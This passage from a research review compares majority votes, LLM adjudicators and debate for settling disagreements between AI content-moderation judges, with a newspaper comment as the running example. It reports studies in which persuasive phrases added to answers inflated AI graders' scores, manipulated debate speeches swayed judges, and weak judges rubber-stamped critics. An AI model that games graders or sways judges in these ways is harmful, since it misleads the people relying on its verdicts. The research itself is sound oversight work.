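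GPT-4o read each full transcript and chose an answer, with instructions to consider the quality of the reasoning rather than the number of votes. It overrode the vote correctly on 70 questions and wrongly on 94, a net loss of 24 questions, or 1.37 percentage points.

He and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected 40% of the wrong majorities and overturned 18% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 2.2. It needed a ratio of 2.9 to match the majority vote, because the majority was right on 74.5% of the splits. In a deadlock where both sides were equally likely to be right, a judge with these rates would choose correctly about 61% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real deadlocks may be harder than these splits, but it shows how a judge could help with ties even if it lowers accuracy on splits.

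He and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o shares the other models' blind spots. GPT-4o is also older than Claude Haiku 4.5, so the judge may have been weaker than one of the models it was judging. Shu suggests another reason late overrides fail, that discussion has already removed most of the disagreement they depend on. Here, though, 39% of questions were still split after two rounds, perhaps because the models were prompted not to change an answer just because others disagreed.

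### Splits where both sides are wrong

The size of GPT-4o's loss depends on how He and colleagues counted splits where neither side was right. When they tried always siding with the minority, they reported 175 correct overrides and 511 wrong ones, which add up to all 686 splits. So they treat the majority as correct whenever the minority is wrong. But most of the questions had more than two possible answers, so both sides could be wrong, and switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change accuracy.

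There are signs that this happened. If the majority was right on all 511 of those splits, its accuracy was 74.5% on the splits and about 74% on the other questions. Agreement would then not have predicted accuracy, whereas Kohli's panel was far more accurate when unanimous. The most likely explanation is that some of the 511 majorities were wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation. The pronoun questions have only two possible answers and show the same pattern, with the majority right on 86% of splits and 84% of the rest.

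GPT-4o's net loss disappears if both sides were wrong in 24 of the 94 cases counted as wrong overrides. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o did not greatly improve on the vote, but weaker evidence that it did worse.

### A classifier that overrides less often

He and colleagues had more success with a small classifier built from decision trees. It doesn't try to answer the question. It uses 22 features of the transcript to estimate the probability that the minority is right:

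- Ten features describe how the models behaved, such as whether the minority kept its position throughout, how often each side introduced new arguments, and how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many models changed their answers.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without seeing the correct answer. It scores each side from 1 to 5, notes whether the minority found an error, and counts the models that switched sides without giving a substantive reason.

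This classifier made 39 correct overrides and nine wrong ones, a net gain of 1.71 points. The ten behavioural features alone gave a gain of 1.25 points, and GPT-4o's eight gave 0.57. Removing the voting features raised the gain slightly, to 1.77 points. Two of the four voting features could not have helped, because the vote margin and the number of different final answers are the same in every 2–1 split.

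The classifier overrides the majority only when its estimate exceeds a threshold. For each of the six collections, He and colleagues tried 91 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 and kept the one with the largest net gain, as long as it left at least 95% of correct majorities unchanged.

He and colleagues chose the thresholds using the correct answers to the same questions on which they report the gain, so the thresholds may be overfitted to those questions and fail on new ones. The classifier's estimates avoid this problem, because each came from a version that had not trained on the question. One collection had only 33 splits, so a few lucky cases could decide its threshold. The net gain on all six collections is also less impressive than it sounds, because a very high threshold allows few overrides and can therefore do little harm.

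He and colleagues acknowledge this risk. When they used one threshold for all six collections, the best value gained 1.08 points. They also picked that value on the same data, but every shared threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 produced a net gain, so the features probably contain useful information.

In another test, He and colleagues overrode the majority only when GPT-4o scored the minority's reasoning far enough above the majority's. With a tuned threshold, this rule made seven correct overrides and three wrong ones, a net gain of 0.23 points, whereas letting GPT-4o decide every split had lowered accuracy. The classifier's lead therefore doesn't prove that language models are bad at comparing arguments, since GPT-4o's comparisons helped a little when they were used only in the clearest cases.

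The gains were also concentrated in maths, where the classifier made 11 correct overrides and no wrong ones. On the pronoun questions, which are closer to the dispute over "they" in the funfair comment, it overrode the majority once in 150 splits. On common-sense questions, the minority was right in 47% of splits, yet the classifier made only three correct overrides and two wrong ones. Arithmetic slips seem to be easier to detect from a discussion than misreadings are.

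An outside checker can also settle splits on some tasks, though not in the newspaper example, where no solver can determine who "they" are. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), five models judged whether 960 short logical arguments were valid, and a logic solver decided the 76 cases that split 3–2. The solver overrode 30 majorities, 19 correctly and 11 wrongly.

### Adjudicators on labelling tasks

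Researchers writing a systematic review, which summarises all the studies on a question, first have to screen thousands of abstracts. In *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash check 66,622 records from 28 medical reviews against each review's criteria. Another program scored how positive each written answer was. Their "majority voting" averages the three models' scores, so it can't deadlock.

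The adjudicator, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read all three models' answers and reasons. It either gave its own answer as a judge or, as a ranker, graded each model's answer from 0 to 1, and a program used the grades to weight that model's score. In the table, average precision measures how near the top of the list the relevant studies were, with 1 being perfect. Work saved is the share of screening avoided by using the ranking instead of reading in random order, while still finding 95% of the relevant studies.

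| Method | Precision, 20 treatment reviews | Work saved | Precision, 8 diagnostic reviews | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each measure | 0.395 | 48.1% | 0.271 | 52.9% |
| Averaged scores | 0.462 | 60.6% | 0.341 | 68.0% |
| Adjudicator as ranker | 0.452 | 52.5% | 0.345 | 59.3% |
| Adjudicator as judge | 0.427 | 51.7% | 0.284 | 55.0% |

Averaging did best overall and the ranker came second. The ranker's lead of 0.004 on diagnostic reviews means little, because there were only eight of them and their scores varied widely. Adjudication also cost more than 14 times as much as averaging.

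Averaging may suit this task because three scores can separate similar abstracts more finely than one verdict. This would also explain why the adjudicator did better as a ranker, a role that kept all three scores. The adjudicator ruled on every answer, whether or not the models disagreed, so the study can't show how it would do on split cases alone.

Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* that whether a judge or a vote works better depends on how complicated the label is. Three models marked the opinions in customer reviews of restaurants and laptops. In the simpler task, they labeled three parts of each opinion: the thing discussed, the words expressing the opinion, and whether it was positive, negative or neutral. The harder task added a category, with 12 options for restaurants and 112 for laptops. The model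 that had done best as an annotator then acted as the judge. It read the review and the three sets of labels, but no arguments for them.

On the simpler task, the strictest vote, which kept only the opinions that at least two models had marked identically, beat the adjudicator in seven of twelve comparisons. On the harder task, the adjudicator won all six comparisons. With the largest models, its F1 score on restaurant reviews was 40.5%, compared with 27.3% for the best vote.

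The vote was a weak baseline on the harder task because models rarely agreed on all four parts. It scored below the best single annotator, which reached 28.4%. The adjudicator could also write new labels, and with the largest models, a third of its four-part labels contained something no annotator had proposed. Much of its gain may therefore come from relabelling the text. A judge choosing between "hateful" and "not hateful" can't write a new label, so the newspaper's task is closer to the simpler one.

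The adjudicator also sometimes made errors by writing new labels. For a review that began "It arrived so fast", the adjudicator marked "delivery" as the thing praised, although the guidelines allowed only words from the text. The strict vote dropped that label because the annotators had described the thing differently.

The choice of adjudicator also mattered. Among the mid-sized models, the adjudicator scored 61.7% on one set of restaurant reviews, while the strict vote scored 66.0%. A much smaller model that reasons at length before answering scored 66.5% when it adjudicated the same annotations.

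### Judging only the point of disagreement

The best evidence for adjudication comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Their system, AgentAuditor, breaks each model's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Where the reasoning diverges, an auditor model reads the shared steps before the fork and a few steps from each branch, then picks the sounder branch. It repeats this at later forks until it reaches an answer.

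For the funfair comment, both sides might agree that the article reports the fair's return and last year's eleven break-ins, but disagree about whether "they" means the family or the burglars. The auditor would compare the arguments on that point and skip the rest of the transcript.

Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor on maths and general knowledge with four systems in which several models work on a question together. They used small open models from 2024. AgentAuditor beat the majority vote by about 3.2 points on average, while an ordinary judge reading the whole transcript scored below the vote in three of the four systems. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question, and the ordinary judge used 1,762.

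Part of this gain comes from training. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches so that it would learn to ignore how many models supported each one. They also tested it with and without training on two collections of factual questions. On TriviaQA, the majority vote was right on 59.9% of questions, the ordinary judge on 58.5%, AgentAuditor without training on 60.9%, and AgentAuditor with training on 63.4%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the figures in the same order were 29.8%, 30.5%, 32.3% and 34.2%. Narrowing the judge's task to the point of disagreement seems to help, but on TriviaQA training helped more. To train an auditor this way, the newspaper would need past disputes with known answers.

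Yang and colleagues report how often each method overrode the vote on contested TriviaQA questions (those where the models gave different answers) and how often the new answer was right. The table combines these rates with the accuracy figures to show the effects of the overrides per 100 contested questions.

| Method | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 13.6 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
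| AgentAuditor without training | 8.0 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| AgentAuditor with training | 9.9 | 3.2 | 12.5 |

The ordinary judge corrected the most errors but changed even more correct answers to wrong ones, as GPT-4o apparently did in He and colleagues' test. The trained auditor raised accuracy even though only 39% of its overrides were right, because about half of them replaced one wrong answer with another. Overrides that are right less than half the time can therefore still raise accuracy when there are more than two possible answers, but with only two labels, as in the funfair case, they lower it.

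The benefit shrank as the models improved. On school maths problems, AgentAuditor gained 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, whose majority vote was already right more than 92% of the time. An auditor also can't help when every model is wrong. In 76% of the TriviaQA cases where the vote was wrong, none of the three models had given the correct answer.

Some of the gain may come from questions on which all three models gave different answers, which Yang and colleagues include among their contested questions. With no majority, the vote can only keep one of the three answers by some fixed or random rule, which is much easier for the auditor to beat. They don't report these questions separately from the 2–1 splits.

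### No test on deadlocks alone

No published study appears to test a transcript-reading judge on true ties alone, even though the vote should be easiest to beat there. One reason may be that researchers usually choose odd-sized panels, which seldom tie. Kohli's nine judges tied on only 11 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the main experiment.

Panels of four judges can often tie. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges decided whether AI agents had succeeded at airline and retail tasks, and they split 2–2 on 27% of conversations. None of the tie rules tried changed the final decision about the agents, but the choice of rule changed the size of the errors. Counting ties as successes exaggerated the difference between two agents on the retail tasks by 8.3 points, while counting them as failures left an error of 0.5 points.

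*Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms* comes closest to using a tie-breaking judge. GPT-5-mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.0 Flash each labelled the position taken in research abstracts, and any label with two votes won. Grok-4 Fast was called again as the judge only when all three labels differed, and it chose the label after reading the abstract, the three labels and a short rationale for each. Because it had already voted on the same abstract, it may have favoured its own earlier reasoning.

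Two other results suggest that a judge might not do much better than chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) contains a theorem about a weak judge that has to choose between two capable models that never resolve their disagreement. The judge is right only about half the time, although this follows almost directly from the assumption that it can barely tell which side is right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, planted beliefs created something like a tie, and reading a debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any open-source model they tried as a judge.

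A tie-breaking judge that reads the transcript should also be more accurate than one extra ordinary vote; otherwise the debate is wasted. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three models to mark statements as pass or fail. Each pair of models disagreed on between 11% and 22% of statements, and the third model settled those ties with its vote, without reading any arguments.

Some ties don't need a debate. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), one judge compared two answers four times, using two prompts and showing the answers in both orders. Some of the 2–2 ties arose because the judge always chose the answer shown first. The newspaper can check for this by swapping the order of the labels in its prompt. If the judge's label changes with the order, the tie may come more from the prompt's layout than from conflicting evidence.

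## When do arguments make a judge more accurate?

Reading arguments has helped some judges and misled others. In experiments from May 2026, Elasky and colleagues investigated why, using tasks where a program could check every answer.

A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A copy of the same model, the critic, read the solution and agreed or disagreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge always saw the whole problem and the solution, whereas some earlier debate experiments hid a text from the judge.

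Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for the verdict "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect", here multiplied by 100. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For "correct", precision is the share of solutions the judge called correct that really were, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge called correct. A judge that calls every solution correct gets a low macro-F1 because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37.8.

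| Debater | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 |

The gains differ slightly from the differences between the rounded scores, and the last two are not significant. In plain accuracy, the three large gains are smaller, at 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points. These gains came mostly from judges no longer endorsing wrong solutions. Extra text alone doesn't explain them, since replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on code.

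### Two conditions for a gain

One condition is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. Being the stronger model isn't enough. In all five pairings, the critic solved more problems than the judge and was even better at checking solutions than at producing them. But in the two pairings where debate failed, the critic's lead over the judge at checking solutions was only 0.7 points or slightly negative.

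The other condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge did any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The table covers cases where the judge's verdict was correct.

| Judge | Checked, in consultancy | Checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
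| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

Once a critic joined in, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking. No person verified Claude's ratings, but slightly unreliable ratings wouldn't explain a 51-point fall. The five pairings can't show whether both conditions are necessary, because the same two pairings failed both.

The table leaves out wrong verdicts, so it also can't show what a judge does when it follows a wrong critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post the same team updated in June 2026, gives some idea. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Part of that drop must come from harder problems, which mislead both the critic and the judge. Even so, the team concedes that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" much of the time, which is hard to reconcile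 with the checking rates.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's score, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. Qwen3.5-122B, the debater in the first pairing, scored 80.1 when it judged solutions alone, not far below the 83.3 that a weaker model from the same family scored after a debate. A newspaper that trusts its strongest model should try it as the judge before adding debaters.

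### A good objection, checked and unchecked

One programming problem gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. (A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it.) The sum is smallest when all the other nodes hang directly from the top one. The top node's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, so the smallest sum is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1, or 5 for a tree with three nodes.

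The proposer's program rejected s as too small only if it was less than n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it answered "Yes" and printed a tree whose sum was 5. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found that they all passed, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that s must be at least 2n − 1. The judge derived this bound itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, added 3 + 1 + 1, and rejected the program.

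The critic's argument reduced a hard question about a long program to a sum of three numbers. But the critic had made a mistake in its opening assessment, where it accepted "Yes" for n = 2 and s = 2, although a tree with two nodes always has a sum of 3.

In another debate, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed a correct objection. The program should have printed 1 for n = 0. It set m to 1, doubled m while it was less than n, and printed 4m, so it printed 4. The critic pointed out that the program failed at n = 0, though it misreported the output as 0. The judge could have confirmed the failure by tracing three lines of code. Instead, it drew up a table that included a nonexistent special case printing 1 for n = 0, and rejected the objection with a stated confidence of 0.99.

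A judge can also invent a fault while appearing to check. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, overruled them, claiming that the program overwrote the end of a list. It ignored the line just above, which prevents this. Its prompt included instructions to verify the solution independently and distrust the proposer's defence. Elasky and colleagues suspect that these instructions encouraged the judge to invent the fault.

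### Rebuttals, prompts and mathematics

Removing those instructions halved the gain in that pairing, from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Debate's score rose slightly, from 83.3 to 84.7, but consultancy's rose more, from 69.2 to 77.4. Replacing the weaker judge with Qwen3.5-122B reduced the gain to 3.3 points, and with both changes it was 1.9 and no longer significant. Much of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from the judge doing badly without it. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, perhaps partly because that judge then returned more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

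Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether it read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. For the Qwen3.5-122B debates, stopping after the critic's opening cut the estimated cost per problem from 5.9 cents to 2.1. With Qwen3-4B as judge, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into endorsements and 28 endorsements into rejections, but the score didn't improve. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals are useful for training models.

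The June update adds olympiad-style mathematics, with these macro-F1 scores:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Consultancy, where the judge hears only the proposer's defence, is a poor baseline here because it made all three judges less accurate than reading the solution with no speeches. The team counts the first two rows as successes because debate beat consultancy. Compared with the solution alone, the critic's opening raised accuracy by 6.8 points in the first row, lowered it by 2.3 in the second and didn't change it in the third. This is the comparison that matters to a newspaper, which has to choose between a judge with advocates and one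 without.

The size of debate's advantage also depends on the metric. A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 can reward a judge merely for dividing its verdicts more evenly. The team responded with other measures that also favoured debate, but in the first row debate leads consultancy by 15.5 points in macro-F1 and only 2.5 points in accuracy.

In mathematics, valid objections were also a less reliable guide to the right verdict. In pilot debates, models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could be right about a step even when the answer, which was all the judge had to assess, was correct. The same can happen with labels, because an advocate may defend the right label badly.

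Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. The newspaper would compare the critic's verdicts with the judge's own, made without debate, then read some short debates to see whether the judge checks the article when someone cites it. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, or the judge only paraphrases the arguments, more rounds are unlikely to help.

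### What misleads a judge

The order in which an LLM judge reads two sides' arguments can change the winner. Suttle and Lillis measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals on which the real judges had split. They gave 20 configurations of LLM judges the same arguments by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, then reversed the order of the parties. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% with GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting.

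Some of these reversals are ordinary noise. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree on up to 15% of trials even if the order of the arguments stayed the same. Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, which is therefore no evidence of an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so noise could change at most 6% of its verdicts, but reversing the order changed 18%.

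Only eight of the 20 configurations consistently favoured one position (three the first party, five the second), so a fixed correction toward one side would be useless for most judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the usual remedy, which is to run the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. On these trials, that rule would have left between 11% and 58% of cases undecided. The rule detects inconsistent verdicts but doesn't settle those cases, so a newspaper that held the debate to break a tie might still have a tie.

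Prompting can also help. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested how well models rank the arguments in online debates and reported that performance varied with an argument's length and position. Combining worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced both effects.

Having the debaters write simultaneously doesn't remove this bias, because the judge still reads one speech first. Speaking order also matters in group discussions. In *When Order Matters* (2026), moving the strongest model from first to last reduced its influence and the accuracy of the final vote.

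People may be just as sensitive to order. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read LLM debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Readers identified the real culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories. The truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could simply mean that the stories where it spoke first were easier.

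Making more arguments helps an advocate with some judges and hurts with others. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, the advocate who made more separate arguments won 59% of the time when the judge was Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, but only 43% when it was Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget. A word limit, such as the 100 words per turn that Carro and colleagues imposed, stops one side from writing more but not from making more arguments.

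Style can move a verdict even when the facts stay the same. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies, extra length or early repetition of a favourable point. Taken together, these changes moved readers toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Ordinary speeches might have less effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six LLM judges.

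Readers who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only 30% of readers identified it. Readers who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Careful readers may be more likely both to cite evidence and to judge correctly, so this doesn't prove that telling a judge to cite evidence would make it more accurate. LLM judges can be swayed too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), adding persuasive phrases to maths solutions raised the scores they received, and none of the judges tested was immune.

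A better advocate has a similar effect. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, four models argued for randomly assigned sides, so the merits of the cases should have cancelled out. Yet the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Knowing the best arguments explains part of this advantage, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. When GPT-4o was given a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat an unaided copy of itself in 56% to 68% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from an even contest.

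Using the same model for both sides removes the difference in skill, but it also gives the false answer as eloquent a defence as the true one. In debates of this kind run by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers planted no beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. As with overriding a majority vote, a judge that starts at 85% accuracy stays there only if it is nearly six times as likely to correct an error as to abandon a right answer.

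Hearing only one side is usually riskier than hearing both. When Suttle and Lillis showed judges a single argument against their initial verdict, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on switched in 93% of trials, though Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger reasoning budget switched in only 7%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B lost much of their accuracy on claims about COVID-19 and climate when a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer. Adding an opponent made them more robust, although the order of speakers still mattered.

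### Advocates overrate their own case

An advocate's confidence may be a poor guide for a judge. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, in 60 debates on public policy. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately estimated their chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3% as they read their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher, although only one side can win.

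Telling debaters to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise in their confidence to about 3 points, but they still finished at 70.1%. When identical copies debated and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50% and ended at 57.1%. Their final confidence was therefore closer to the truth with the explicit reminder, even though it rose more during the debate.

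These figures are the debaters' estimates of winning, not of being right, and the debaters had no choice of side. But an advocate's confidence doesn't help the judge if it rises after every exchange, whatever the opponent writes. The newspaper should leave such estimates out of the transcript, because it can't assume that a panel of judges would discount them. Prasad and Nguyen found that their AI jurors disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, despite an effort to choose balanced topics.

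### When there is no fact to check

Code and puzzles have answers that a program can verify. The funfair dispute is partly about what "demeans" means, so both conditions are harder to meet.

To find out whether a critic is more accurate than the judge, the newspaper needs correct labels. It could use its editors' past rulings and count a critic as better if it predicts them better. That works where editors mostly agree. When comments divide the editors evenly, no critic can predict an individual editor's ruling much better than a coin toss, so a critic's arguments can't make the judge much more accurate on those comments.

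A judge can still check some claims about meaning. In Steging and colleagues' privacy-policy case, the plaintiff won by pointing to the policy's definition of geolocation data. An advocate could cite a definition in the newspaper's policy, or a similar comment that the editors removed last year, and the judge could look it up. But if neither source settles how harsh a remark must be, the judge can only decide which argument it finds more convincing.

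Elasky and colleagues ran into this problem with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Their review flagged 552 cases of instructions with more than one reasonable reading. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the start and end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs returned ten dates, as the instructions asked. The judge endorsed the programs, but the official test required nine dates. In earlier experiments on the original tasks, judges wrongly endorsed solutions 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame the faulty instructions and tests.

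The judge was right about the dates according to the task's wording. No argument from that wording could have shown that the test's author had meant nine. Elasky and colleagues fixed the task by rewriting the instructions to match the test, and they dropped four other tasks whose two readings led to opposite verdicts. A newspaper can also rewrite an unclear policy to match what its editors meant, at least when they agree on what that was.

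The split appeals are more like the dispute over "demeans", because competent judges had already disagreed about them. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and choose the more persuasive one. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Like the LLM judges, both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall. But the LLM judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did, so the models were responding to something the graduates didn't value.

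Even without knowing the right label, the newspaper can test whether the judge is following the better advocate. It can have two different models argue over the funfair comment, then swap sides and argue again. If the swap changes the verdict from "hateful" to "not hateful" over repeated trials, the judge is following the advocate. If the verdict stays the same, the better advocate probably didn't decide it, though the editors may still disagree with the label.

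## Which cases should be debated, and which should stay unresolved or go to a person?

A debate can settle a dispute when one side can point to something the other has missed, but not when both sides have read everything correctly and disagree only about where the category's boundary is. The funfair comment could lead to either kind of dispute.

If a judge missed the line about the eleven break-ins, an advocate can quote it. An advocate can also quote a policy clause that the judge overlooked. If the newspaper's policy says that any accusation of crime against an ethnic group counts as demeaning, quoting that clause settles what "demeans" covers. Some disputes about a word are therefore factual in practice, because a written policy already answers them.

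Without the clause, both judges agree that "they" means the family and that the comment hints at theft without alleging it, but only one thinks a hint is enough to demean people. Nothing in the article or the policy settles that disagreement. Advocates can still argue, and one of them will win, but the judge will then be choosing how strict the newspaper should be.

One way to tell these situations apart is to ask each disagreeing judge what would change its label. If the answer is a fact the judge could look up in the article or the policy, a debate may help. If it is a different definition, the case belongs with the people who write the policy. A person is also the better choice when the missing fact is somewhere else, such as in the commenter's earlier posts. A model's answer about what would change its label may be wrong, so this is only a rule of thumb.

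### Judges take sides on debatable questions

A judge can't be relied on to notice that a question has no settled answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether biting your nails in public is rude and whether parallel universes exist. It tested five models on these questions in several ways, always allowing a neutral answer or a tie.

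Each model first answered directly. It then judged two short answers, one for each side, written by another copy of itself, either comparing them or scoring each separately. Finally, two copies debated for three rounds, and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of neutral results, averaged over the study's ten question sets.

| Model | Direct answer | Comparing two answers | Scoring each answer | Judging a debate |
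|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61.5 | 6.0 | 61.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 11.4 | 32.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4 | 0.3 | 37.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 0.4 | 29.0 | 61.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.8 | 13.1 | 33.0 | 37.6 |

On political and social controversies, GPT-4o was neutral 94% of the time when asked directly, 18% when comparing two answers and 28% after a debate. Radharapu and colleagues illustrate this shift by asking whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The direct answer is neutral, the judge of two answers prefers the large circle, and the judge of the debate prefers the close friends.

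All five models called more ties after a debate than when they compared two short answers, so having to compare seems to reduce neutrality more than debate does. The comparison prompt also changes the question by telling the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and a judge can find a question debatable yet think one answer better written. Either way, the newspaper would have the problem of getting a firm label on a comment that the model itself might call debatable.

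On questions with conflicting evidence online, GPT-4o answered neutrally 85% of the time when the prompt mentioned a neutral answer and 31% when it didn't. So the newspaper's judge should be able to answer "the policy does not settle this", although the table shows that offering a tie is often not enough.

Using different models as debaters barely changed how often a judge called a tie. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of which models debate, but a stable tie rate doesn't show that the same side kept winning.

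Neutrality also isn't always the right response to disagreement. One of the test's questions is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute which questions belong in such a test, and that developers may want a model to take a position on some contested matters.

### Asking a judge to describe the dispute

The newspaper could ask an LLM judge what each side is relying on instead of which side is right. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The test used 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. The models answered fourteen questions about the legal philosophy behind each opinion, such as whether it relied on a law's wording or its purpose. Three annotators with legal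 training answered the same questions.

All ten models agreed with the annotators more often when they read the opinion and the dissent together than when they read each separately. Seeing the opposing case may make a side's assumptions easier to recognise. But the annotators had also read both together, so part of the gain may come from giving the models the same material the annotators had. The models were describing the arguments, so the result doesn't show that reading both sides helps a judge pick the right side.

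The models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say", and all ten did so more often on questions that divided the annotators. For seven of the ten, the most common mismatch was the model giving this answer when an annotator chose a side. So these newer models gave the uncertain answer fairly readily when the task was to describe an argument. The newspaper could have a judge describe the disagreement in a note for an editor, explaining that one side counts a hint of theft as demeaning and the other requires an explicit accusation.

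### Does a forced label hide a choice of values?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. One of their examples is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered yes, but models gave the opposite answer under other prompts. "Landscaping" can mean improving how land looks, maintaining its natural features or altering it more generally. The answer depends on which meaning the model uses, and a confident yes hides that there were others.

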